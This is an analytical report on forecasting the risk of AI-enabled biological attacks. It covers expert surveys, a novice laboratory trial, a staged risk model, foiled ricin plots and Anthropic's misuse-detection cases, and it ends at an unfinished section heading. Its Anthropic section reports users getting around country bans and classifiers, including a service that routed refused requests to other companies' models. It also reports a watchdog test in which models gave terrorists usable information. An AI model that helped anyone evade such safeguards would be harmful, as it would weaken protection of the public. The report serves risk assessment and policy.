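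The Forecasting Research Institute asked all participants to estimate the risk of an epidemic in 2028, then to estimate it again under thirteen different assumptions about AI. One assumption was that AI came to match the top virology team in the first quarter of 2026. Under that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, and the superforecasters answered similarly.

A forecaster can check such a pair of numbers by turning the condition round. If U is the epidemic and c is the AI result, then:

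P(c | U) = P(c) × P(U | c) / P(U)

Suppose someone gives AI a 10 percent chance of matching the virologists by early 2026. The formula gives 0.1 × 1.5 / 0.3, so this person must believe that if an epidemic does happen in 2028, there is a 50 percent chance that AI had matched the virologists by early 2026. Anyone who finds that too high would have to lower the 1.5 percent or raise the 0.3 percent. If the starting chance is above 20 percent, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so one person can hold both the 1.5 and 0.3 percent estimates only if they think such an early match unlikely. Most participants did, since they expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040.

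A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of the ability that the test measures. Experts may have taken a high score in early 2026 as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general, including in skills the test does not cover. This could explain why the median expert put the risk slightly lower, at 1.25 percent, in a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. One would expect the risk to be higher in that scenario, because making a live virus is much closer to an attack than answering questions about troubleshooting. With 46 experts, the gap may be noise, but either way it is a good reason not to read much into small differences between scenarios.

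The safeguards that brought the influenza scenario back down to 0.4 percent removed about 90 percent of the risk that AI had added. Besides jailbreak protection and DNA screening, they required companies to keep their models' weights (the files that make up a trained model) private, so the 0.4 percent estimate does not apply if anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

After collecting the forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had already passed the virology threshold. AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. The experts had therefore badly underestimated AI when they gave their estimate of 0.3 percent, and by their own answers they should have raised it to about 1.5 percent.

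### A survey around the laboratory trial

Later in 2025, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about Active Site's trial of laboratory novices. Before seeing the results, the respondents predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
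| Whole panel's median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The group that knew the work best was the least accurate, perhaps because its members had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But none of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the usual level, so this is weak evidence about whom to ask next time.

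The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Laboratory accidents counted as well as attacks. The median was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the panel gave 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more. The 15 people who predicted the trial best had a median of 0.18 percent, not much different from everyone else's.

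Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Even this small fall is uncertain, because the starting figure depends on which people are counted. The institute's main text gives 0.3 percent as the median for all 77 people, but a footnote gives 0.3 percent for the 65 who returned and 0.2 percent for the full panel. If the footnote is right, leaving out 12 people changed the median by 0.1 percentage points, as much as the trial did.

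#### What a different result would have meant

Participants also imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did. In the 25 percent case, the success rate without AI was still 5 percent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the estimated risk.

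These three points lie almost on a straight line, with every ten percentage points of novice success adding between 0.20 and 0.24 percentage points of risk. If the line continued down to zero success, the risk would still be about 0.2 percent. If so, most of the risk at 5 percent success would come from trained scientists, governments or accidents rather than novices. This fits the survey's finding that, after the trial, participants lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus much more than their estimates of the risk of an outbreak.

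In the earlier safeguard example, the government should buy the safeguard if the annual risk exceeds 0.75 percent. The line reaches that risk if about 27 percent of novices in a repeat trial succeed with AI. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that policymakers could now interpret. On this panel's figures, such a gain would raise the risk to about 0.6 percent, which is twice the starting level but not enough to justify buying the safeguard.

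The panel's median forecast for the AI group was well short of that, at 7 percent in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in a 2030 trial. If these forecasts are right, another trial of novices would probably not change the government's decision. However, forecasters in the earlier survey had expected AI to need at least five more years to match the virologists, so an official should hesitate to cancel a trial just because its result seems predictable.

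### Did people update as they said they would?

Conditional forecasts are useful as warnings only if forecasters would stand by them once the condition is met. The two surveys allow a rough check. By the time of the trial survey, AI had matched the virologists, yet the median risk was again 0.3 percent rather than the 1.5 percent forecast for that case. The surveys differed, however, so this may not mean that forecasters ignored the test result.

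| | Capability survey | Trial survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the 0.3% median | 46 experts | 77 people, including 30 superforecasters |
| Outcome in 2028 | Epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| When people answered | Before April 2025 | After August 2025 |
| AI matching the virologists | Hypothetical, in early 2026 | Already a fact |

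The wording cannot explain the low figure, because the trial survey counted more kinds of disaster and should have produced a higher one. The date of the virology result cannot explain it either, because AI reached the threshold about a year earlier than the capability survey had assumed, which gave models more time to improve before 2028.

The difference in panels is a better explanation, though probably not a complete one. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of extinction from pathogens than experts did, but in the capability survey the two groups roughly agreed. Chance also matters when opinions vary this much. Interpolating between the quartiles of the trial survey gives a 95 percent interval for its median of roughly 0.05 to 0.5 percent, which is wide but doesn't include 1.5 percent.

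Safeguards may explain much of the rest. By late 2025, AI companies had begun to run classifiers that block dangerous requests. Someone who expected the classifiers to work and DNA screening to improve by 2028 could have accepted every number in the capability survey and still answered about 0.4 percent. Some participants may also not have known about the virology result.

The experts who gave the 1.5 percent estimate may also have imagined that an AI matching a team of virologists could guide anyone through the work. The model that met this condition in April 2025 was more limited, and the trial later showed that such models did little to help beginners finish. The estimate could therefore have been sensible for the AI the experts imagined but too high for the actual model.

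The comparison therefore doesn't show that people failed to update, but an official still has to decide which figure to use. In the safeguard example, a risk of 1.5 percent justifies the purchase and a risk of 0.3 percent does not. The later figure should normally take priority, since those forecasters could consider everything that had happened in the meantime. But if it is low because they expected companies and governments to maintain safeguards, it doesn't justify going without them. For that decision, the official would need an estimate of the risk without safeguards.

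#### The same people before and after

The trial survey offers a cleaner comparison, because 65 people answered twice. They had expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed and learned that about 5 percent had. Their answers about a future trial implied that a success rate of 5 percent instead of 25 percent would lower their estimate of outbreak risk from 0.7 to 0.3 percent, a fall of 57 percent. Their median estimate actually fell by a third, and 39 of the 65 did not lower their estimates at all.

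People therefore seem to have moved their forecasts in the direction they had said they would, but by less. Rounding alone makes the size of the shortfall uncertain, because a reported fall from 0.3 to 0.2 percent could be anything from almost no change to a 57 percent drop. The hypothetical questions were also about newer models, and a given success rate might mean something different for those models in 2028.

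Participants might have had good reasons not to change their forecasts. One who thought that trained biologists posed most of the risk had little to learn from the results of novices. Another might have agreed with METR that a trial can understate what AI will do in practice, because users take time to learn to use a model and other developers may need months to build tools around it.

It is also unclear how much of the change was due to the trial. Participants had seen one another's forecasts, and three months of other news had passed. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best should have been the least surprised by it, yet their median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent, proportionally more than the whole panel's. One or two people can shift the median of such a small group, but the drop suggests that something besides surprise at the trial contributed to the change.

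Researchers could settle this cheaply at the next trial. They would ask all the panelists in advance how each possible result would change their estimates, then show the real result to a random half and collect new estimates from everyone. The difference between the two halves' new estimates would measure the effect of seeing the result, which the researchers could compare with the changes the panelists had predicted.

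### A model of the stages

Righetti estimates the stages separately. The model covers attacks by a single person or a group of up to five, and counts an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. It divides potential attackers into biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training, graduates in science and engineering, and everyone else with enough money. Five of Righetti's six quantities give the expected number of epidemics:

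Epidemics per year = E × sum over groups of (A × L × O × R)

In each group, A is the number of people, L the share who could make a virus, O the share of those who could also manage the practical side without anyone stopping them, and R the share of capable people who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic.

(Some of Righetti's tables describe O as the share of people whom someone would stop, but the calculation uses it as the share who get through.)

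In the AI scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by ten percentage points, and a panel of security experts judges that AI helps such graduates write satisfactory attack plans. Righetti then changes the following figures.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
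| Could make a virus, before | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people, before | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts a year per million capable people, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The number of people who could carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to 1.05 percent, because biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the expected attacks at the start and AI helps them least.

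#### Which assumptions matter most

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations to get these results, but multiplying the central estimates gives nearly the same answer and makes it possible to change one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions changed | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| Success also rises in the other two groups | 0.69% |
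| Graduates and everyone else also become twice as willing to try | 1.14% |

The trial result that defines the scenario produces only about a third of the increase. Almost half comes from the assumption that people will be more willing to attempt an attack once they think AI could help them succeed. That assumption is plausible, but no laboratory trial tests it. Greater willingness has such a large effect only because it applies to a much larger number of capable people. If willingness doubled and laboratory success stayed the same, the risk would rise only to 0.20 percent.

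The second condition, better attack plans, does not directly change any figure, because Righetti assumes that AI's planning help roughly cancels out the lower ability of the extra people who now get past the laboratory stage. If AI helped with laboratory work but not planning, O should fall and the risk would be lower than in the table.

The starting level of intent is even harder to estimate. Past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Attempts to assassinate American presidents, which Righetti considers a reasonable comparison, suggest about 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03, with a 90 percent range from 0.003 to 0.3. Using 0.01 in the AI scenario would give an annual risk of about 0.7 percent, and using 0.1 would give 2.7 percent.

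Public records may also miss most attempts. They contain about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year. Righetti thinks governments with private information are more likely than outside researchers to narrow this estimate.

Misjudging every group's intent by the same factor would change both the starting risk and the risk with AI, but not the ratio between them. If every group were only a third as willing to attack as Righetti thinks, the risk would rise from 0.05 to 0.35 percent, still a sevenfold increase. Capability tests can therefore help estimate the ratio, but an official choosing a safeguard needs to know the absolute risk, which depends mostly on judgements that no capability test can check.

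#### Wide intervals and severe epidemics

Righetti's 90 percent range is 0.02 to 1.4 percent before the AI scenario and 0.15 to 12.75 percent within it. The top of each range is much further from the median than the bottom is. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), the mean risk is about 0.35 percent before the scenario and 2.6 percent within it, both more than twice the median. Someone who wants to minimise expected loss should use the mean, so quoting only the medians understates the case for a safeguard.

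The severity of an attack can matter more than any of this. The safeguard example assumed that an attack would cost $1 trillion. In Righetti's model, the average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, which would cost about $21 trillion at the model's implied value per death. The same safeguard would then pay for itself at an annual risk of 0.04 percent, and every median estimate from the two surveys and the model would justify buying it. Two officials who agree on the chance of an epidemic could still disagree about the safeguard because they expect epidemics of different sizes.

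#### What the reviewers changed

Righetti asked each of the 11 reviewers to spend about five hours making their own estimates. In their median estimate, AI raised the risk from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The six experts among them estimated a smaller effect, with a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, or threefold instead of sevenfold. The experts expected AI to increase the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's final figure.

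Some reviewers thought the cost of equipment and materials would still hold most people back. Others declined to raise the willingness figures because they found doing so too speculative. One did not believe AI could solve the technical problems for a person working alone. Another, however, expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people do.

All 11 reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering, so their agreement with the general picture is weaker support than agreement from people who hadn't read it. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew at each stage, with 90 percent ranges that covered about a factor of ten for the number of people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

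The capability survey also found a roughly sevenfold increase, from a median risk of 0.3 percent to about 2 percent in the scenario that Righetti considers closest to the model's. Righetti suggests that the survey's figures are higher than the model's partly because laboratory accidents can also cause epidemics. However, the survey's higher threshold of 100,000 deaths should have lowered its figures. The two sources are not fully independent, because Righetti co-wrote the survey and used some of its answers when estimating the stages. But Righetti had not seen the survey's overall median when making the 0.15 percent estimate, so the agreement still provides some support for the estimates.

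### Better ways to ask

A forecast tied to a single threshold is hard to use once AI has passed it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating risk at several levels of AI capability instead. Analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, experts assume it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and estimate the probability that an attacker using that model would succeed at one stage of an attack. Analysts then fill in the values between these estimates to form a curve. When a new model appears, they can use its benchmark score to find a new risk estimate on the curve without surveying experts again.

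The three hypothetical results in the trial survey form a simple version of such a curve. For biology, finding the right benchmark is a harder problem. Murray and colleagues want a benchmark made up of realistic tasks instead of many short questions, on which the best models still score well below the maximum. The Virology Capabilities Test fits poorly because it consists of short questions and no longer separates the leading models clearly. Murray and colleagues have tried their method mainly on cyberattacks, where they can compare the estimates with far more real incidents.

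They also specify that each expert first works alone, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The group then discusses the estimates, and everyone may revise their own before an analyst combines them. Convergence like that in the trial survey is useful if people have corrected misunderstandings, but a group can also converge on the wrong answer.

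To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities and falsified three, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. But this was only one person, and cybersecurity experts have plenty of experience with real attacks. An error in an estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic would be much harder to recognise.

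Forecasters have to judge how finely to divide an attack into stages. Murray and colleagues point out that smaller stages are easier to estimate and to match with narrow benchmarks. But a detailed model can leave out routes that an expert would have considered when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also picture different routes when estimating different stages, so the product of their estimates might describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

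Dividing the problem into stages can also bias the answer downwards. Righetti warned reviewers that people estimating a later stage often forget to assume that the earlier ones have succeeded. The few graduates who could make a virus would probably be unusually skilled and determined, so they should have a better than average chance of avoiding detection. Someone who sets the probability of each of four stages 30 percent too low ends up with 0.7^4, or about 24 percent, of the correct figure. Righetti therefore also asked for a final overall estimate, which could differ from the product of the stage estimates.

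*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is, although the European Union's code of practice requires AI companies to use it. The paper compares models built from separate scenarios, such as those of Murray and colleagues, with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

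A network would suit the problem of willingness in Righetti's model. It could link AI's abilities to people's chances of success, and those chances to their decision to try. A new trial result would then change both estimates, which Righetti had to adjust by hand. But Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for such networks, and the number of probabilities needed grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with five causes needs 32.

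For attacks by individuals, it would make sense for forecasters to work on estimating intent before adding more detail about laboratory work. Righetti's 90 percent range for how often capable science graduates would try to attack spans a factor of 100, and modeling the laboratory stages in more detail would not narrow it.

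## Foiled plots and detected misuse as early warnings

A foiled plot provides evidence of intent, which capability tests cannot measure. In November 2025, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a doctor from Hyderabad who they allege had begun making the poison ricin for a branch of Islamic State. According to Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), the doctor had used ChatGPT for research and had not yet isolated the toxin. A question about foiled plots could have resolved "yes" that week without anyone being poisoned.

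An arrest like this is a precursor event, and so is an AI company's discovery that a customer has misused its model. Both involve people pursuing their own aims, whereas in an experiment researchers have to play the attacker. DW reported that the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses and got usable information 32 percent of the time. That result shows how the models would respond to a terrorist, but not whether any terrorists are making such requests.

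The police stopped the Hyderabad plot themselves, so the warning was useful mainly against anyone who might try next and was not already close to an attack.

### What near misses can predict

Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, such as deaths and injuries, from leading indicators, such as overdue inspections. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 injure nobody. Many companies concluded that preventing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

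An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 workers, showed the weakness of this idea. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its American refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents, which have different causes, so a company can lower them without repairing the faulty equipment that could lead to an explosion.

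BP had received better warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same unit had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade, and that liquid had often risen too high in its tower during start-up. These near misses were early stages of the eventual accident. The American Petroleum Institute later published a standard for tracking leaks and activations of safety equipment at refineries separately from injuries.

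Forecasters need to sort plots in the same way. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the plotters generally produced crude, impure material. Another ricin plot may help forecasters predict poisonings, but the arrest of someone trying to make a transmissible virus would be a much more relevant near miss for predicting epidemics.

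People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a relevant foiled plot. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged managers whose projects had narrowly escaped failure about as favourably as managers whose projects had simply succeeded. An official might likewise take a foiled plot as proof that existing defences are adequate. The police did catch this group, but the plot also shows that someone was trying to attack, and the official still needs to know how many similar groups the police miss.

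### What investigators have found

As of early December 2026, no completed chemical or biological attack on the public record would resolve an AI uplift question "yes". Attackers reportedly used chatbots in some completed attacks, but those were bombings. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned group researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the deadly explosion at New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, lists alleged chatbot use in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The reports filed under that incident include The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025).

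The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch research institute, reviewed plots of this kind in October 2026. Its report, *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025 and analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. It focuses on Europe and North America and on help with preparing attacks, so it leaves out propaganda.

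These rules make the total a poor count of chemical and biological plots. It includes plots involving any weapon, but it excludes the Hyderabad case, which falls outside the region, and would exclude a private poisoning, which would not count as terrorism. AI's contribution can also be unclear at the time of an arrest. ICCT begins with a teenager whom Canadian police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police alleged that the teenager had used AI in the planning, but most details remain secret.

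#### The Hyderabad ricin case

The Hyderabad ricin plot is the clearest reported example of a terrorist toxin plot involving a chatbot, but the evidence about the chatbot is thin. The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor's ricin terror plot* reports that the doctor followed instructions a handler had sent through Telegram. According to Indago, he also used ChatGPT and search engines to research materials and where to get them. An official close to the investigation told ThePrint, in *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, that the police did not know how pure the material was or how the group meant to use it. The article does not mention AI.

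Alexe's account of the chatbot relies on Indago's assessment. Indago, a technology company, used software to draft the assessment from Indian news reports in under two hours. It did not edit the text of the finished draft, and it advises readers to verify critical details. The doctor may well have used ChatGPT, but a question writer should have better evidence than this before resolving a question. A trial may provide it, since India's National Investigation Agency has charged the doctor and two other men with conspiring to carry out mass poisoning, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026).

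#### A domestic poisoning case

A case in Charlotte, North Carolina, may come closer to a completed attack. A woman was arrested and charged with the attempted first-degree murder of her estranged husband, according to NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025). An officer's affidavit quoted by The Independent says she had used ChatGPT to research lethal drug combinations and several plant poisons. It was unclear which drug she had allegedly given him.

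If a court found that AI had materially enabled the attempt, Manifold's market on uplift might resolve "yes". No court has found this so far, and if one did, traders would probably disagree about whether spiking a drink belongs in the same category as using nerve gas.

### Anthropic's five cases

AI companies can sometimes detect misuse long before the police do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The scientists, or the services that gave them access, had got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries.

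| Research | Did Anthropic's biological classifier block it? | Possible peaceful use |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more harmful | Yes, when first detected | Vaccines and treatments |
| Avian influenza's adaptation to mammals | Only on stronger models | Early detection of dangerous natural strains |
| How orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | No | Weakening the virus |
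| Animal venoms | Largely not | Painkillers and antidepressants |
| Redesigned toxins | Largely not | New medicines |

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It was worried about the chikungunya project partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. In the toxin project, the researcher told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in progress reports. These are reasons for suspicion, but a military institute may also work on vaccines, and a scientist may hide details from competitors.

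The effort to avoid detection is also weaker evidence of weapons work than it seems, because anyone in a blocked country would have to conceal their location to use Claude, even for designing a painkiller. Anthropic said it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases because the users were in unsupported regions. These facts would make it hard to resolve a question about whether Anthropic had banned anyone for biological weapons work.

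People who have read the same evidence disagree about it. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Klein's description is easier to defend from the published facts, since Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, the institutions and most of the agents.

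The scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed that they were doing basic or defensive science. Investigators reading such a researcher's private messages might have found nothing incriminating.

Intent is easier to judge in some other fields. Anthropic also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Most people could recognize this as weapons work without a panel of experts.

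The five cases are also weak evidence of uplift. The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifier had confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The orthopoxvirus case involved a much stronger model, Opus 5, which drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. That probably saved a lot of time, but a laboratory with high-containment facilities presumably already employed people who could write such an application.

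It is also unclear whether Anthropic stopped the research. The operator of the service behind the chikungunya request regained access within days of the ban, and Claude later helped edit material from the same project. Anthropic concludes that its cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat due to Claude. The cases do show that research groups with laboratories and government support want to use these models, which is useful to know because trials with novices cannot reveal it.

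### What a rising count can mean

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 groups a year try to use AI for a biological attack. Investigators detect, stop and report 10 percent of the attempts. The other 36 together create the 0.54 percent annual attack risk from the earlier safeguard example. The table shows what happens if monitoring improves, or if more groups try but hide better.

| | Attempts | Share detected | Reported cases | Undetected attempts | Annual attack risk |
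|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 | 0.54% |
| Better monitoring | 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 | 0.48% |
| More attempts, better hidden | 80 | 5% | 4 | 76 | 1.14% |

Better monitoring doubles the number of reported cases, although the number of attempts stays the same. The risk falls because investigators stop four more groups. An official who assumed that risk rises in proportion to reports would put the risk at 1.08 percent, above the 0.75 percent at which the safeguard pays for itself. The official would then spend $5 billion a year to prevent $3.2 billion of expected damage.

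The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If twice as many groups try and the share caught falls by half, the number of reports stays at four while the risk more than doubles. The safeguard would then save an expected $2.6 billion a year, net of its cost, but the official would see no reason to buy it.

Small counts are also noisy. If 12 cases fell at random across two years with the same risk and monitoring, the second year would have at least eight of them about 19 percent of the time. A doubling from four to eight would therefore be weak evidence that risk had changed, even if monitoring had stayed the same.

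#### Companies choose what to publish

Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for developing biological weapons. A count based on company reports would therefore have risen from zero to five in September 2026, regardless of any change in the number of attempts. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so their number is weak evidence of how common such work is.

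Anthropic also searched a 30-day period for use of its models by institutions linked to hostile states, and counted about 35 separate research projects. The majority were ordinary civilian science, but some could have been seriously misused. If Anthropic repeated this search every month by the same method, a change in the result would be more informative than a change in the number of case studies it chose to write up.

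Blocking dangerous requests can also make them harder to count. In the chikungunya case, the service began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic would then see fewer suspicious requests, even if the researchers were asking as many questions as before. A company that counted only its own blocked requests could mistake that drop for progress.

Some misuse and interest in weapons become known only through interviews, and a list of arrests and company bans could easily miss them. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports on interviews by Cambridge researcher Antonia Jülich with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. They described strong enthusiasm for AI, and some said that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI remained conventional.

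### AI use does not prove uplift

People planning crimes use chatbots for many of the same reasons as everyone else, so chatbots will appear in more and more case files even if they don't affect the outcome. One faction in Jülich's study used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

People also made ricin at home before ChatGPT existed. In September 2020, a woman in Quebec made it and mailed it to the White House and to eight law enforcement officials in Texas, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The doctor in Hyderabad had medical training, a handler's instructions and, reportedly, ChatGPT, but had not finished making ricin when the police arrived. Two cases are too few to show that chatbots are useless to poisoners, but they do show why a question writer should not assume that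 a suspect who used AI needed it.

An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), calls AI's role "pivotal" because the chatbots provided information that facilitated the harm. A library book could also meet that standard, and the entry does not address whether the attackers could have managed without the chatbot.

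Criminal courts often have little reason to address it either. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports an indictment for offences concerning biological weapons and the possession of a toxin. Prosecutors can prove possession without showing how the accused learned to make or obtain the poison. If they don't need the suspect's chatbot history, they may never publish it.

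A civil case could be more informative. In November, KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reported that the husband in the Charlotte case had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave his wife step-by-step details. His lawyers have reason to argue that the chatbot mattered, and OpenAI's have reason to argue that she could have found the same information elsewhere. That dispute is close to the uplift question, although a settlement would leave it unresolved.

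The difference between use and uplift can decide whether a precursor question has any value. The government in the earlier example puts a 20 percent probability on a dangerous AI capability and should buy the safeguard only if that probability exceeds 37.5 percent. Suppose the chance of a foiled plot involving a chatbot in a given year is 60 percent if the capability exists and 50 percent if it doesn't. Such a plot would raise the probability of the capability only to 23 percent. The government shouldn't buy the safeguard whether or not a plot is foiled, so the question has no value for this decision.

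Now suppose the question counts only plots in which investigators find that AI gave the plotters something they could not otherwise have obtained. Suppose also that the chance of a "yes" is 30 percent if the capability exists and 5 percent if it doesn't. A "yes" would raise the probability of the capability to 60 percent, and the question would be worth about $0.18 billion for each year of protection. That is more than 20 times the value of waiting to learn from an attack, but less than the $0.32 billion value of a test with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity. The figures are invented, and the 5 percent assumes that investigators rarely mistake plotters' use of AI for uplift.

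### Fixed rules and independent adjudication

A proponent of using precursor events could reply that most of these faults are in the reporting and that governments could correct them. Every AI company would have to report the same kinds of event, including embarrassing ones, by the same dates. Companies would also report how many conversations they had screened and whether their detection methods had changed. Independent experts with access to the confidential evidence would then judge each case.

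Europol, the European Union's police agency, already includes foiled and failed attacks in its terrorism figures. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports 45 attacks across ten EU countries in 2025, about half of which were foiled or failed. But Europol keeps no statistics on "nihilistic" violence, in which young people attack others for excitement or online status, because definitions differ and some of it counts as ordinary crime. Agencies will also need to agree on a definition of AI-assisted plots before they can count them consistently.

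Fixed rules would deal well with selective publication but less well with changes in detection, because a company cannot report how many cases it missed. It could estimate the share of cases it detects by having testers imitate suspicious customers and counting how many its monitoring catches. If that share rose from 10 to 20 percent while reports doubled from four to eight, the official in the earlier example would know that the number of attempts had probably stayed at about 40.

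Another check is to estimate the total number of attempts by comparing two separately compiled lists of detected ones. Suppose a company detects eight attempts, the police detect ten, and two are on both lists. The company has found two of the police's ten cases, or 20 percent, so its eight cases suggest a total of 8 / 0.2 = 40. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It is very imprecise with such small numbers, since one shared case would imply 80 attempts and four would imply only 20. It also assumes that the two lists are independent. Careless plotters are likely to appear on both and careful ones on neither, which would make the true total higher than the estimate.

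An AI company that expected every report of misuse to bring a fine or a new restriction would have a reason to look for misuse less carefully. Some legal protection for prompt reporting would reduce that incentive, although it should not cover a company that ignored a danger it had already found. American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA since 1976, with some protection from penalties if they broke a rule by accident. The programme encourages people to admit mistakes, but its managers warn that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is.

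Independent adjudicators could see the names and messages that a company has to withhold from the public. They could also judge intent and uplift separately, so that a suspicious project that got little help from AI would not receive the same label as a serious plot that depended on it. They would still disagree about some cases, as Klein and Weber did. Where the evidence of intent was ambiguous, publishing the range of their opinions would be more honest than forcing a "yes" or "no".

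Uplift is easier to investigate after a foiled plot than after a catastrophe, because the suspects are often alive and their devices intact. Adjudicators could give vetted people with similar training a search engine and see whether they found the same information as the plotters, without making anything. If most of them found it within a day, the chatbot probably did little more than save the plotters time. But this would test only the search for information. A chatbot may also have kept a discouraged plotter going, and the test cannot show what that person would have done without it.

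## How to write leading-indicator questions that can trigger action

A government that wants to use laboratory trials and foiled plots as warnings has to turn them into questions with dates, thresholds and consequences. None of the published questions described earlier commits anyone to act when it resolves. Question writers can avoid this by starting from a decision and working backwards to the question.

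### From a decision to a question

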